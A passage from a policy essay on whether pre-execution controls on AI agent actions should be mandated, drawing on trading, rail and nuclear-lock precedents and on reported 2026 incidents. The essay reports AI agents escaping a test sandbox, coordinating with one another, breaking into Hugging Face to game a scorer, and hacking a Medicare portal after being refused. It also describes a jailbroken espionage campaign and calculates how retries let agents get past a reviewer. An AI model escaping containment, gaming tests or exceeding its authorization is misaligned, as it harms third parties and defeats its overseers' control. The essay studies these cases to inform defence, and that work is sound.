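where Q is the number of shares the customer ordered, F the number already traded and O the number in orders still on the market, including the new one. Another part of Knight's system had recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

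A limit on the whole firm's exposure would have taken effect later but could still have prevented most of the loss if it had blocked new orders automatically. Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on that one account.

The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven good servers, which switched on the old feature there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while the staff looked for the cause.

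Before the rule applied, Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. The firm fixed that fault but did not look more widely for others. The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not accept as certifying that the controls complied. An inspector would probably have learned more by feeding duplicate orders into a test copy of the router than by reading these documents.

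The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what Knight had already lost through its own mistake. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight lacked the checks that the rule required, so the case is weak evidence against compulsory checks and much better evidence against relying on self-certification, even when a firm's own money is at stake. It is harder to establish how many errors the rule has prevented, because brokers have little reason to publicise the orders they block. The rule is still in force, and the SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025) deals with the paperwork it requires.

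The comparison with AI works best for payments. A stock order has only a few fields, and a gate can check its price against the current market price. A gate has no such reference for an email to a customer or a change to a medical record. Knight's router also repeated the same error thousands of times, which a counter can catch. An AI agent might do serious damage with one unusual action that breaks no numerical limit.

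### Trains

In 2008, a commuter train crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Congress responded with the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, according to Bloomberg News (2020). This system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't slow down or stop in time.

The system has to act early because trains take so long to stop. The braking distance is roughly

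d = v² / 2a

where v is the train's speed and a is the rate at which the brakes slow it. A train travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that loses 0.25 metres per second every second needs 1,250 metres. If the computer waits until the train is 1,000 metres from a stop signal, braking will no longer prevent the train from passing it. The system therefore has to predict the result of doing nothing, much as the gate for breaker 12 predicts the load on Line 8. It is an easier prediction than most, because a train can move only along its track.

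The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the US rail safety regulator, lists four kinds of accident that the system should prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering an area where people are working on the track
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

The law applies only to main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger service, and to the largest freight railroads' main lines that carry at least five million gross tons a year and certain hazardous materials. It covered 57,536 route miles and 41 railroads. Each railroad runs the system on its own track, and the regulator certifies the system. Other companies' trains must also respond to it, including when they cross from one company's track to another's without stopping. AI agents that hand work to agents in other organisations have no common arrangement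 of this kind.

The industry missed the 2015 deadline, and Congress extended it to the end of 2020. On September 30, 2020, the system was still inactive on about 223 of the required miles, according to a Federal Railroad Administration (2020) progress report. The regulator announced completion on December 29, two days before the new deadline and 12 years after the law passed.

The federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, or roughly $59,000 per mile. The railroads also spent their own money, so the total cost was higher.

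Claims Journal (2020) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board has said the system could have prevented numerous fatal crashes. This judgment is based on crashes that happened without the system, so it does not show how many crashes the system has prevented since. But it is fairly convincing, because the Board's investigators can often work out how fast a train was going and where the brakes would have had to come on. It also means that the five extra years put passengers at real risk.

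The system does nothing about a car stuck on a level crossing, which is not one of the four accident types. Ronald Batory, who headed the regulator at the time, called it a "risk reduction system" and said it did not replace the people who run trains.

Blocking suits railways better than AI agents for two reasons. Stopping a train is usually safe, so a fail-closed design makes sense, and a train can't look for a way round the block. Slow installation is also easier to excuse on a railway, because a train in 2020 could still have the same four kinds of accident as a train in 2008. A rule that described today's AI tools in detail could be out of date long before 12 years had passed, which is another reason to define actions by their effects.

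### Nuclear weapons

The people responsible for US nuclear weapons refer to the "always/never rule". According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and never detonate at any other time or for any other reason. These two requirements conflict. A lock can stop an unauthorized person from setting off a bomb, but it can also jam, or stay shut in a war because the code never arrived.

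By the early 1960s, allied pilots in Europe stood by in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. At some airfields, the only visible American control was a young sentry with a rifle. A congressional committee questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The committee worried that a bomb could go off without an American decision.

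In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The locks, which became known as permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks:

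1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or battle.
4. Make a stolen weapon useless.

He thought the available locks would probably achieve the first and would deter the third, but could not fully achieve the last. A thief with enough time might get around the lock, so the weapon would need a way to destroy itself if someone tried. His review did not cover the legal question. A drafter of AI rules could likewise state whether a gate is meant to stop an agent's mistakes, an intruder or both.

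The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they valued readiness more. Wiesner replied that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. The remaining danger was that a unit might not receive its code, which he considered a problem of communication and management. In an emergency, commanders could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, but this would restore the earlier risk as well as the earlier readiness.

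Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which was expected to cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964. Installation took much longer. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no lock.

The way the government organises the work still reflects the division between readiness and safety. The Department of Defense holds the weapons for most of their lives and must be ready to use them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs them and develops their safety technology. Under a 1983 agreement, both departments share responsibility for safety, security and control. This shared responsibility gives some protection against a commander who would trade safety for speed, but compromises remain. For example, one explosive is much less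 likely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it is heavier and bulkier, so some warheads don't use it.

Both halves of the rule are expressed as probabilities. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For the "always" half, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step. An operator of an AI gate could set similar but far less demanding targets, one for harmful actions that get through and another for legitimate actions that the gate refuses.

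Modern warheads contain a switch, called a stronglink, that keeps electrical power away from the parts that cause a detonation until the switch receives a particular pattern of pulses. The weapon cannot store the pattern that represents human intent, so a person has to enter it. Similarly, an AI agent should not hold the credential that releases its own actions.

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed security and reliability checks. Each must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, a requirement that many AI approval prompts would not meet.

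The rule does not extend to the President, who alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks notes that several nuclear-armed countries give one leader this legal authority, even though two-person checks are common further down the chain of command. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that the US procedure rightly keeps the decision away from the military but does too little to restrain a president who wants to strike first without good cause. A permissive action link checks whether an order is authorized but cannot judge whether it is wise, and an AI gate that checks only for a valid approval has the same limit.

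There has never been an unauthorized American nuclear detonation, even before 1962, so the record alone can't show how much the locks contributed. They also offer less protection once a war has begun. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that the US system concentrates on preventing nuclear use before the President has authorized any, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

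The comparison with AI fails mainly because people almost never want a nuclear weapon to act, but they want an AI agent to act often. A lock that blocks every use of a weapon therefore does little harm in peacetime, while an AI agent that did nothing would be pointless. The government also owns every American nuclear weapon and keeps it under guard, whereas anybody can download some AI models and run them at home.

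### What these controls have in common

Each control covers a short list of actions, sits at a point those actions have to pass through, and belongs to an organisation that a regulator can identify. The last two rows of the table apply the same three tests to AI agents.

| | Actions covered | Where the block sits | Who must keep it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | Orders that break a limit or look mistaken | The broker's connection to the exchange | The broker |
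| Trains | Movements that lead to four kinds of accident | The train's brakes | The railroad |
| Nuclear weapons | Arming or launching | The weapon or its launch system | The Departments of Defense and Energy |
| An agent that operates breaker 12 | Commands to critical breakers | The breaker's control system | The electricity company |
| A general office agent | None, until a law lists some | Many programs and websites | Unclear when several companies are involved |

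The breaker agent meets all three conditions, as would a bank that checks payments or a supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The general office agent might write a program, send an email and change a shared file in the same minute, and each action could take a different route. Its operator, its developer and the owner of the receiving system might all have reason to say somebody else should have stopped it. If someone runs a downloaded model on a rented computer, investigators might not be able to identify the operator.

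These precedents therefore support compulsory blocks on particular systems, such as breakers and payment networks, but give little support to a rule that every AI agent must have a gate. Knight's failure also shows that meeting the conditions is not enough. The firm had a list of forbidden orders, an obvious place to check them and a legal duty to do so, but it still left the last step before orders reached the market unguarded.

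Three cases can't prove that a mandate needs all of these conditions. Lawmakers may simply have chosen problems that were easy to describe and inspect, and a mandate without a natural chokepoint might still do some good. But its supporters would need evidence from other cases.

### Whether the national security label made a difference

Only the nuclear locks began as a national security measure. The national security label probably helped Kennedy decide quickly. He gave the order eight days after the date on Wiesner's memo, while the SEC received 47 comment letters on its rule and adopted it almost ten months after proposing it. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) then gave the locks top priority.

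The label did much less to speed up installation. The SEC's rule began to apply about 18 months after the proposal, mainly because many brokers only had to adjust software they already had. The railroads needed 12 years to equip trains and track. Some nuclear weapons in Europe still had no lock 12 years after Kennedy's order, despite the highest national priority. The amount of equipment to change and the owners' willingness to change it seem to have mattered more than the label.

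The label also made the programme secret. There are good reasons to hide the details of a nuclear lock, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a missing control. By contrast, the SEC published its account of Knight's failure 14 months after the accident, so every other broker could check its own router for the same gaps.

The label also did not change how the controls worked. A permissive action link compares the entered code with the correct one, a broker's gate compares an order with a limit, and both block the action if the check fails. The government Kennedy led owned the weapons, which gave him an advantage that did not come from the label. Private companies own most of the AI agents that a mandate would cover, so a government regulating them is closer to the position of the SEC.

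## Whether dangerous AI actions are a national security threat

Supporters of treating dangerous AI actions as a national security matter argue that agents can now cause serious harm, faster than people can respond, to systems that a country depends on. They also argue that the firms that build and run agents invest too little in protection because they don't pay for all the damage. They conclude that the state must require prevention.

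Security officials and some politicians already discuss AI as a national security threat. In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said the agency had to think about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He also said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that more than 125 British lawmakers want the government to recognise "superintelligence" as such a threat. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads their campaign through the group ControlAI.

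Both warnings are mainly about future systems. A gate in front of breaker 12 is for agents that companies can use today, and several incidents in 2026 make it possible to test whether the argument holds for those agents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the test in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability.

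Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

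Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to pass. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A gate can block a forbidden command without determining the agent's motive.

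Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, from July 9 to July 13. According to OpenAI, the agents:

- ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets
- took full control of at least one of the machines underneath, and gained administrator-level access to a group of machines
- copied passwords and other credentials, four private code repositories and some private data.

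The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents proposed a change to a private repository, but nobody merged it. FedScoop adds that they reached customer content in only five datasets, all related to cyber testing. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

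Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to cover only the week from July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The broad account is still fairly reliable, because Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials.

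### Whether a gate would have refused it

These agents ran without the kind of gate described in earlier sections, so any answer must be inferred from what they did.

The first outward action was a connection from the test environment to the internet. A control could have refused it, and OpenAI had in effect already forbidden it, since the environment was meant to prevent such connections. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt, but the agent then got out through a shared internal service that had its own connection. A law requiring OpenAI to forbid the connection would therefore have added nothing. Requiring someone to search for other routes out might have helped, although an inspector could have missed the flaw in the shared service, which was previously unknown.

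Hugging Face had the next chance to stop the agents. A gate would probably have let them upload their dataset, because they had valid credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and uploading datasets is a normal use of the site. But reading the company's stored passwords, or starting a program with control of a whole machine, is rare and dangerous enough that a careful operator would list it as high-risk. Blocking those steps might have confined the agents to a few processes. Hugging Face has since put stricter checks on what its machines will run.

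OpenAI makes a stronger claim for the automatic reviewer in Codex, which it had not switched on for ExploitGym. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments after the attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

"Most" may not be enough against agents that keep trying. Suppose an attack needs *k* dangerous steps, the reviewer blocks each attempt with probability *b*, and an agent can try each step up to *n* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

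(1 − bⁿ)ᵏ

Take five steps and a reviewer that blocks 95% of attempts:

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 20 | 11% |
| 100 | 97% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer that has refused a command once will often refuse it again, but hundreds of agents that share their discoveries will help the attacker by varying their attempts. The number of retries matters as much as the quality of the check. A gate that froze an agent's access after refusing it ten times and alerted a person might have ended a campaign in which so many actions failed.

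### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case is less favourable to a gate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it moved on to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

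The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a way to give the server instructions without an account. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no deletions and no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

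OpenAI would probably not have listed the action beforehand. The agent's job was to send requests to public statistics websites, which most operators would leave unchecked or only log. The harmful request went through the portal's public reporting interface, so a gate not designed to detect the flaw could have let it through as an ordinary query. A rule against creating files on other people's computers might have caught the test file, but not necessarily the reading.

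A rule based on the agent's history would have had a better chance of stopping the breach. The gate could hold all further requests to a website once the site has refused the agent a few times. But websites constantly refuse requests because a page has moved or needs a login, so the rule would produce many false alarms. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was better placed to prevent the breach by repairing or retiring the old system. The responsible minister has asked officials to move the portal's data to a better-protected system.

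### The incidents compared

Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. A gate could hold any connection to a computer not on a list of permitted targets. But staff who believe a test environment is closed may see no reason to put a gate inside it.

The last two columns of this table are inference.

| Incident | Outward action | Could a control have refused it? | Would the operator have listed it? |
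|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the escape | Connecting to the internet | Yes, if it covered every route | Yes. OpenAI had already forbidden it |
| Hugging Face, the break-in | Reading stored passwords, taking over machines | Probably, at Hugging Face's end | Probably |
| Medicare portal | A harmful request to a public website | Only by knowing the flaw or counting refusals | Probably not |
| Anthropic's tests | Breaking into outside organisations | Yes, with a list of permitted targets | For ordinary work, yes. In a supposedly closed test, perhaps not |

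### How well the four steps hold up

The first step in the argument is that agents are able to cause serious harm, which is now hard to deny. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, and expects hostile groups to copy the approach. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The harm done was modest, and neither break-in is known to have hurt anybody or stopped an essential service.

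The claim about speed needs restating, because a person could have followed any one of the recovered actions. They came every 22 seconds on average, however, and reviewing them all at three minutes each would have taken 880 hours. The agents also moved quickly through the important stages. Over a weekend, they took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one Hugging Face process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

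But the agents' speed did not cause the longest delays. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over.

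The Medicare case was slower still. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the breach, and its security team had known about it for at least 29 of those days. The email went to a public inbox, where staff found it a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

This is a better argument for prevention than the usual one about machine speed. In both cases too few people were paying attention, and a gate works even when nobody is. The same point also supports less burdensome measures, such as a duty to report incidents quickly and a rule that certain alerts stop a test automatically.

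The third step, about systems a country depends on, has the least evidence. AI researchers rely on Hugging Face, but a country can function for a week without it. The statistics portal is separate from the main Medicare system. Neither attack reached a power grid or a hospital ward. Supporters therefore have to predict that agents able to break into a technology company could also break into a water company with two security staff. That is plausible, and waiting for proof would mean waiting for a damaging attack.

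The forecast also combines two dangers. A utility's own agent might send a wrong command, or somebody else's agent might break in. The gate at breaker 12 helps with both as long as the attack ends in a command to the breaker. It would not stop an intruder from copying customer records or locking the billing computers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a simpler remedy for the first danger. It advises keeping autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health, according to the House of Lords Library.

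### Who pays for the damage

The July attack gives some support to the fourth step. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products, but Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists because of a test it had no part in. A company that can leave these costs to others has less reason to spend money on a better barrier.

OpenAI did bear some of the cost of its mistake. It rebuilt some of its own systems and stopped all training of the model that had led the attack. Neither company has published figures showing how the total cost was divided, so OpenAI's share is unknown.

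If companies don't pay for the harm their AI systems cause, a legislature could make them liable instead of requiring prevention. The Center for AI Safety wants cloud companies to be liable for AI systems that escape human control and run on their hardware. Liability suits a case like Hugging Face, where the victim survived and the company responsible could afford to pay. It suits a fatal blackout much less, since money can't repair the harm. The four steps therefore support compulsory gates for a few grave actions, but they don't yet show that a security agency should be in charge of those gates.

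### Mistakes, hijacking and hostile states

"Dangerous AI actions" covers three threats, and a gate is much better against some than others.

In the first case, an agent goes beyond its instructions, as in both the Hugging Face and the Medicare attacks. The operator wants the agent to stop and controls the software around it, so the operator has the motive and the means to install a pre-execution control. The operator's main difficulty is predicting which actions to forbid.

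In the second, an outsider takes over a legitimate agent. The attacker might plant an instruction in Line 7's repair file telling the agent to open breaker 21. An attacker can look for the worst action that the rules allow. If the policy lets the agent open any breaker on the repair list, the attacker will try to change the list. The defence therefore depends on narrow permissions and on evidence that the attacker can't edit, such as a repair order that the agent's account can read but not write. The threat would become national if hundreds of utilities used the same agent and one planted instruction reached them all.

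In the third, a hostile state runs its own agent. Anthropic concluded in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers had told the model that it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests.

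An approval gate run by the operator would have been useless in that case, because the attackers were the operator and would have approved everything. They already had people deciding when to go ahead. Anthropic closed their accounts, but it can't do that to a group that runs a downloaded model. The remaining option is for targets to control what agents can do on their systems. A bank, for example, could refuse a bulk export of its customer records whether the request came from a spy's AI agent or the bank's own.

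The espionage case fits the national security label best, but it is also where a duty on AI operators would achieve least. The label fits an agent's mistake less well. Nobody attacked Australia on June 19, and a regulator who treated the incident as hostile might have looked for a foreign enemy and neglected the old server.

### Hostile states will not install the block

TJ Marlin, a security executive who supports an AI kill switch, raised this objection about criminals who use open or foreign models. It applies with more force to governments. OpenAI indirectly supports the objection by predicting that attackers will deliberately build groups of agents more sophisticated than the July group.

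The reply is that a state can protect its own circuit breakers without the attacker's cooperation. But if hostile states are the main worry, the duty should shift to the owners of essential systems and cover commands from any source, including people. The mandate then starts to look like ordinary infrastructure protection, with little specific to AI.

### Delay and competition

Slower agents could also weaken a country's defences. When Hugging Face began studying the attack, it sent records of the intruders' commands to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

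Unlike those safeguards, which screened the content of requests, a pre-execution control applies to actions. Reading an attacker's commands changes nothing outside the model, so a well-drafted rule would not have blocked this work. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Defenders also need to disconnect machines and cancel passwords, and they can't wait for a committee to approve each step when an attacker moves from one server to a whole network in 13 hours. An operator could authorise these steps in advance, as long as staff can reverse them. The permission would need a cap, because an intruder could otherwise trick the defensive agent into cancelling everybody's password. The Australian Signals Directorate, writing about the same incident, sees both opportunities and risks in using agents for cyber defence.

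The argument from competition usually concerns models. Rivera describes the Trump administration's position that American leadership in AI requires freedom from unnecessary rules. He notes that a June 2026 executive order rejects mandatory government licensing or advance clearance for models. People who worry about China also argue that a country that slows its own companies loses the lead to one that doesn't.

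A gate on breaker commands would not delay the release of any model. It might make American agents a little slower or more expensive, but the difference should be small if the gate covers only a short list of grave actions. A gate on every action would be a more serious handicap. The Hugging Face case shows how a badly aimed safeguard can help a foreign competitor, since refusals led a defender to use a Chinese model. No study in this debate has measured how much a narrow mandate would harm a country's AI industry, so both sides are arguing from general principles.

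### Existing law and familiar precautions

Rivera would rather companies apply the security practices they already know. He wants limits on each agent's access, short-lived credentials and human approval for major changes, including at hospitals and utilities. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds that the July attacker's speed and independence were new but its methods were familiar, and it recommends the same remedies as before.

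They are right about the remedies. Pre-execution control is largely an old security idea, as Anderson's 1972 report shows. But they haven't shown that companies will use these remedies without a legal duty. Rivera himself cites a survey in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the previous year. The organisations that answered may not be typical, but the figure casts doubt on relying on voluntary practice.

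Existing law may not cover some dangerous AI actions. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, but hacking laws generally punish people who meant to break in, and it seems nobody at OpenAI did. Safety law for power or medicine can require pre-execution controls in those fields without any new theory of AI, but it would not have covered a research agent on a statistics website. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the Medicare breach has strengthened its case for doing so, according to Information Age.

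Rasser (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026) accepts that advanced models raise security concerns but objects to handling them through improvised orders. He wants Congress to create a review agency with defined powers. The agency would judge models, so mandatory controls on AI actions would still need their own law.

### The worst incidents happened in company tests

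In its defence, OpenAI argues that the July models differed from the product customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that they ran with reduced safeguards. In a later experiment, the company found that its normal product settings could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. If this result holds, an ordinary business faces a far smaller risk than the headlines suggest.

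The drop to a hundredth of the original rate is OpenAI's own preliminary measurement, and even that lower rate could produce many attacks across millions of runs. Businesses can choose other settings, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The Medicare agent was researching on the internet, not taking a hacking test.

Outsiders also can't tell how many such incidents there have been. OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks after it happened, and only by searching through billions of past runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious cases, including which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. That would help a regulator decide whether internal tests are unusually dangerous or only seem so because they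 are recorded better.

It made no difference to the people affected that the agents were part of a test. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing, discussed earlier, has this problem. So would a mandate limited to products on sale, which would have missed the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure. A rule on dangerous actions should therefore cover a developer's internal agents whenever they could reach other people's computers, even if the developer believes they can't.

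## What national security powers would add and what they would cost

An ordinary energy regulator could require AI commands to breaker 12 to pass a check before they execute, much as the SEC required checks on stock orders. A legislature could instead give the job to security officials, who can act faster, use classified information and keep their reasons secret.

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against an AI company, Anthropic, and set up a voluntary security review of new AI models. These measures governed who could use a model or on what terms, but did not check individual AI actions. They are still the best available evidence of how security officials would run mandatory controls on AI actions.

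### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things:

- Classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify.
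- A voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

An earlier draft from May allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14.

The order says its section on models does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing one. It gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer whose review dragged on for 60 days could not sue under it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the arrangement as "voluntary in form" but notes that it is this administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has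 gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The framework was due by August 1. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep it secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the government still had not published it, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

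Some critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary" licensing system. One of its examples is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first gave to only a small group of companies, apparently at the government's request. The foundation supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral. But De Mooy, a policy consultant, similarly thinks that developers probably comply because they would lose more by resisting. She says that about 100 organisations have early access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

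### The June export-control order

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence, including its own foreign employees. A legal analysis on Mondaq says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

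The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser says Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

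Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including a Chinese one, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

The shutdown ended in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable returned on July 1. Rasser says the shutdown lasted 18 days, counting to the lifting of the controls, while De Mooy says 19, which fits a count to the return of public access.

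Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That aim is much broader than fixing a flaw in a safeguard, and no company could test whether its product meets it.

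The legal basis is also doubtful. The government relied on a 2018 export law, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

The episode also shows that the executive order's ban on licensing gives little protection. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

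### Who may block the government's own AI?

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

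On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government was also trying to stop defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

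Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

On August 27 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo, which it finished after taking two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. By then it had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked.

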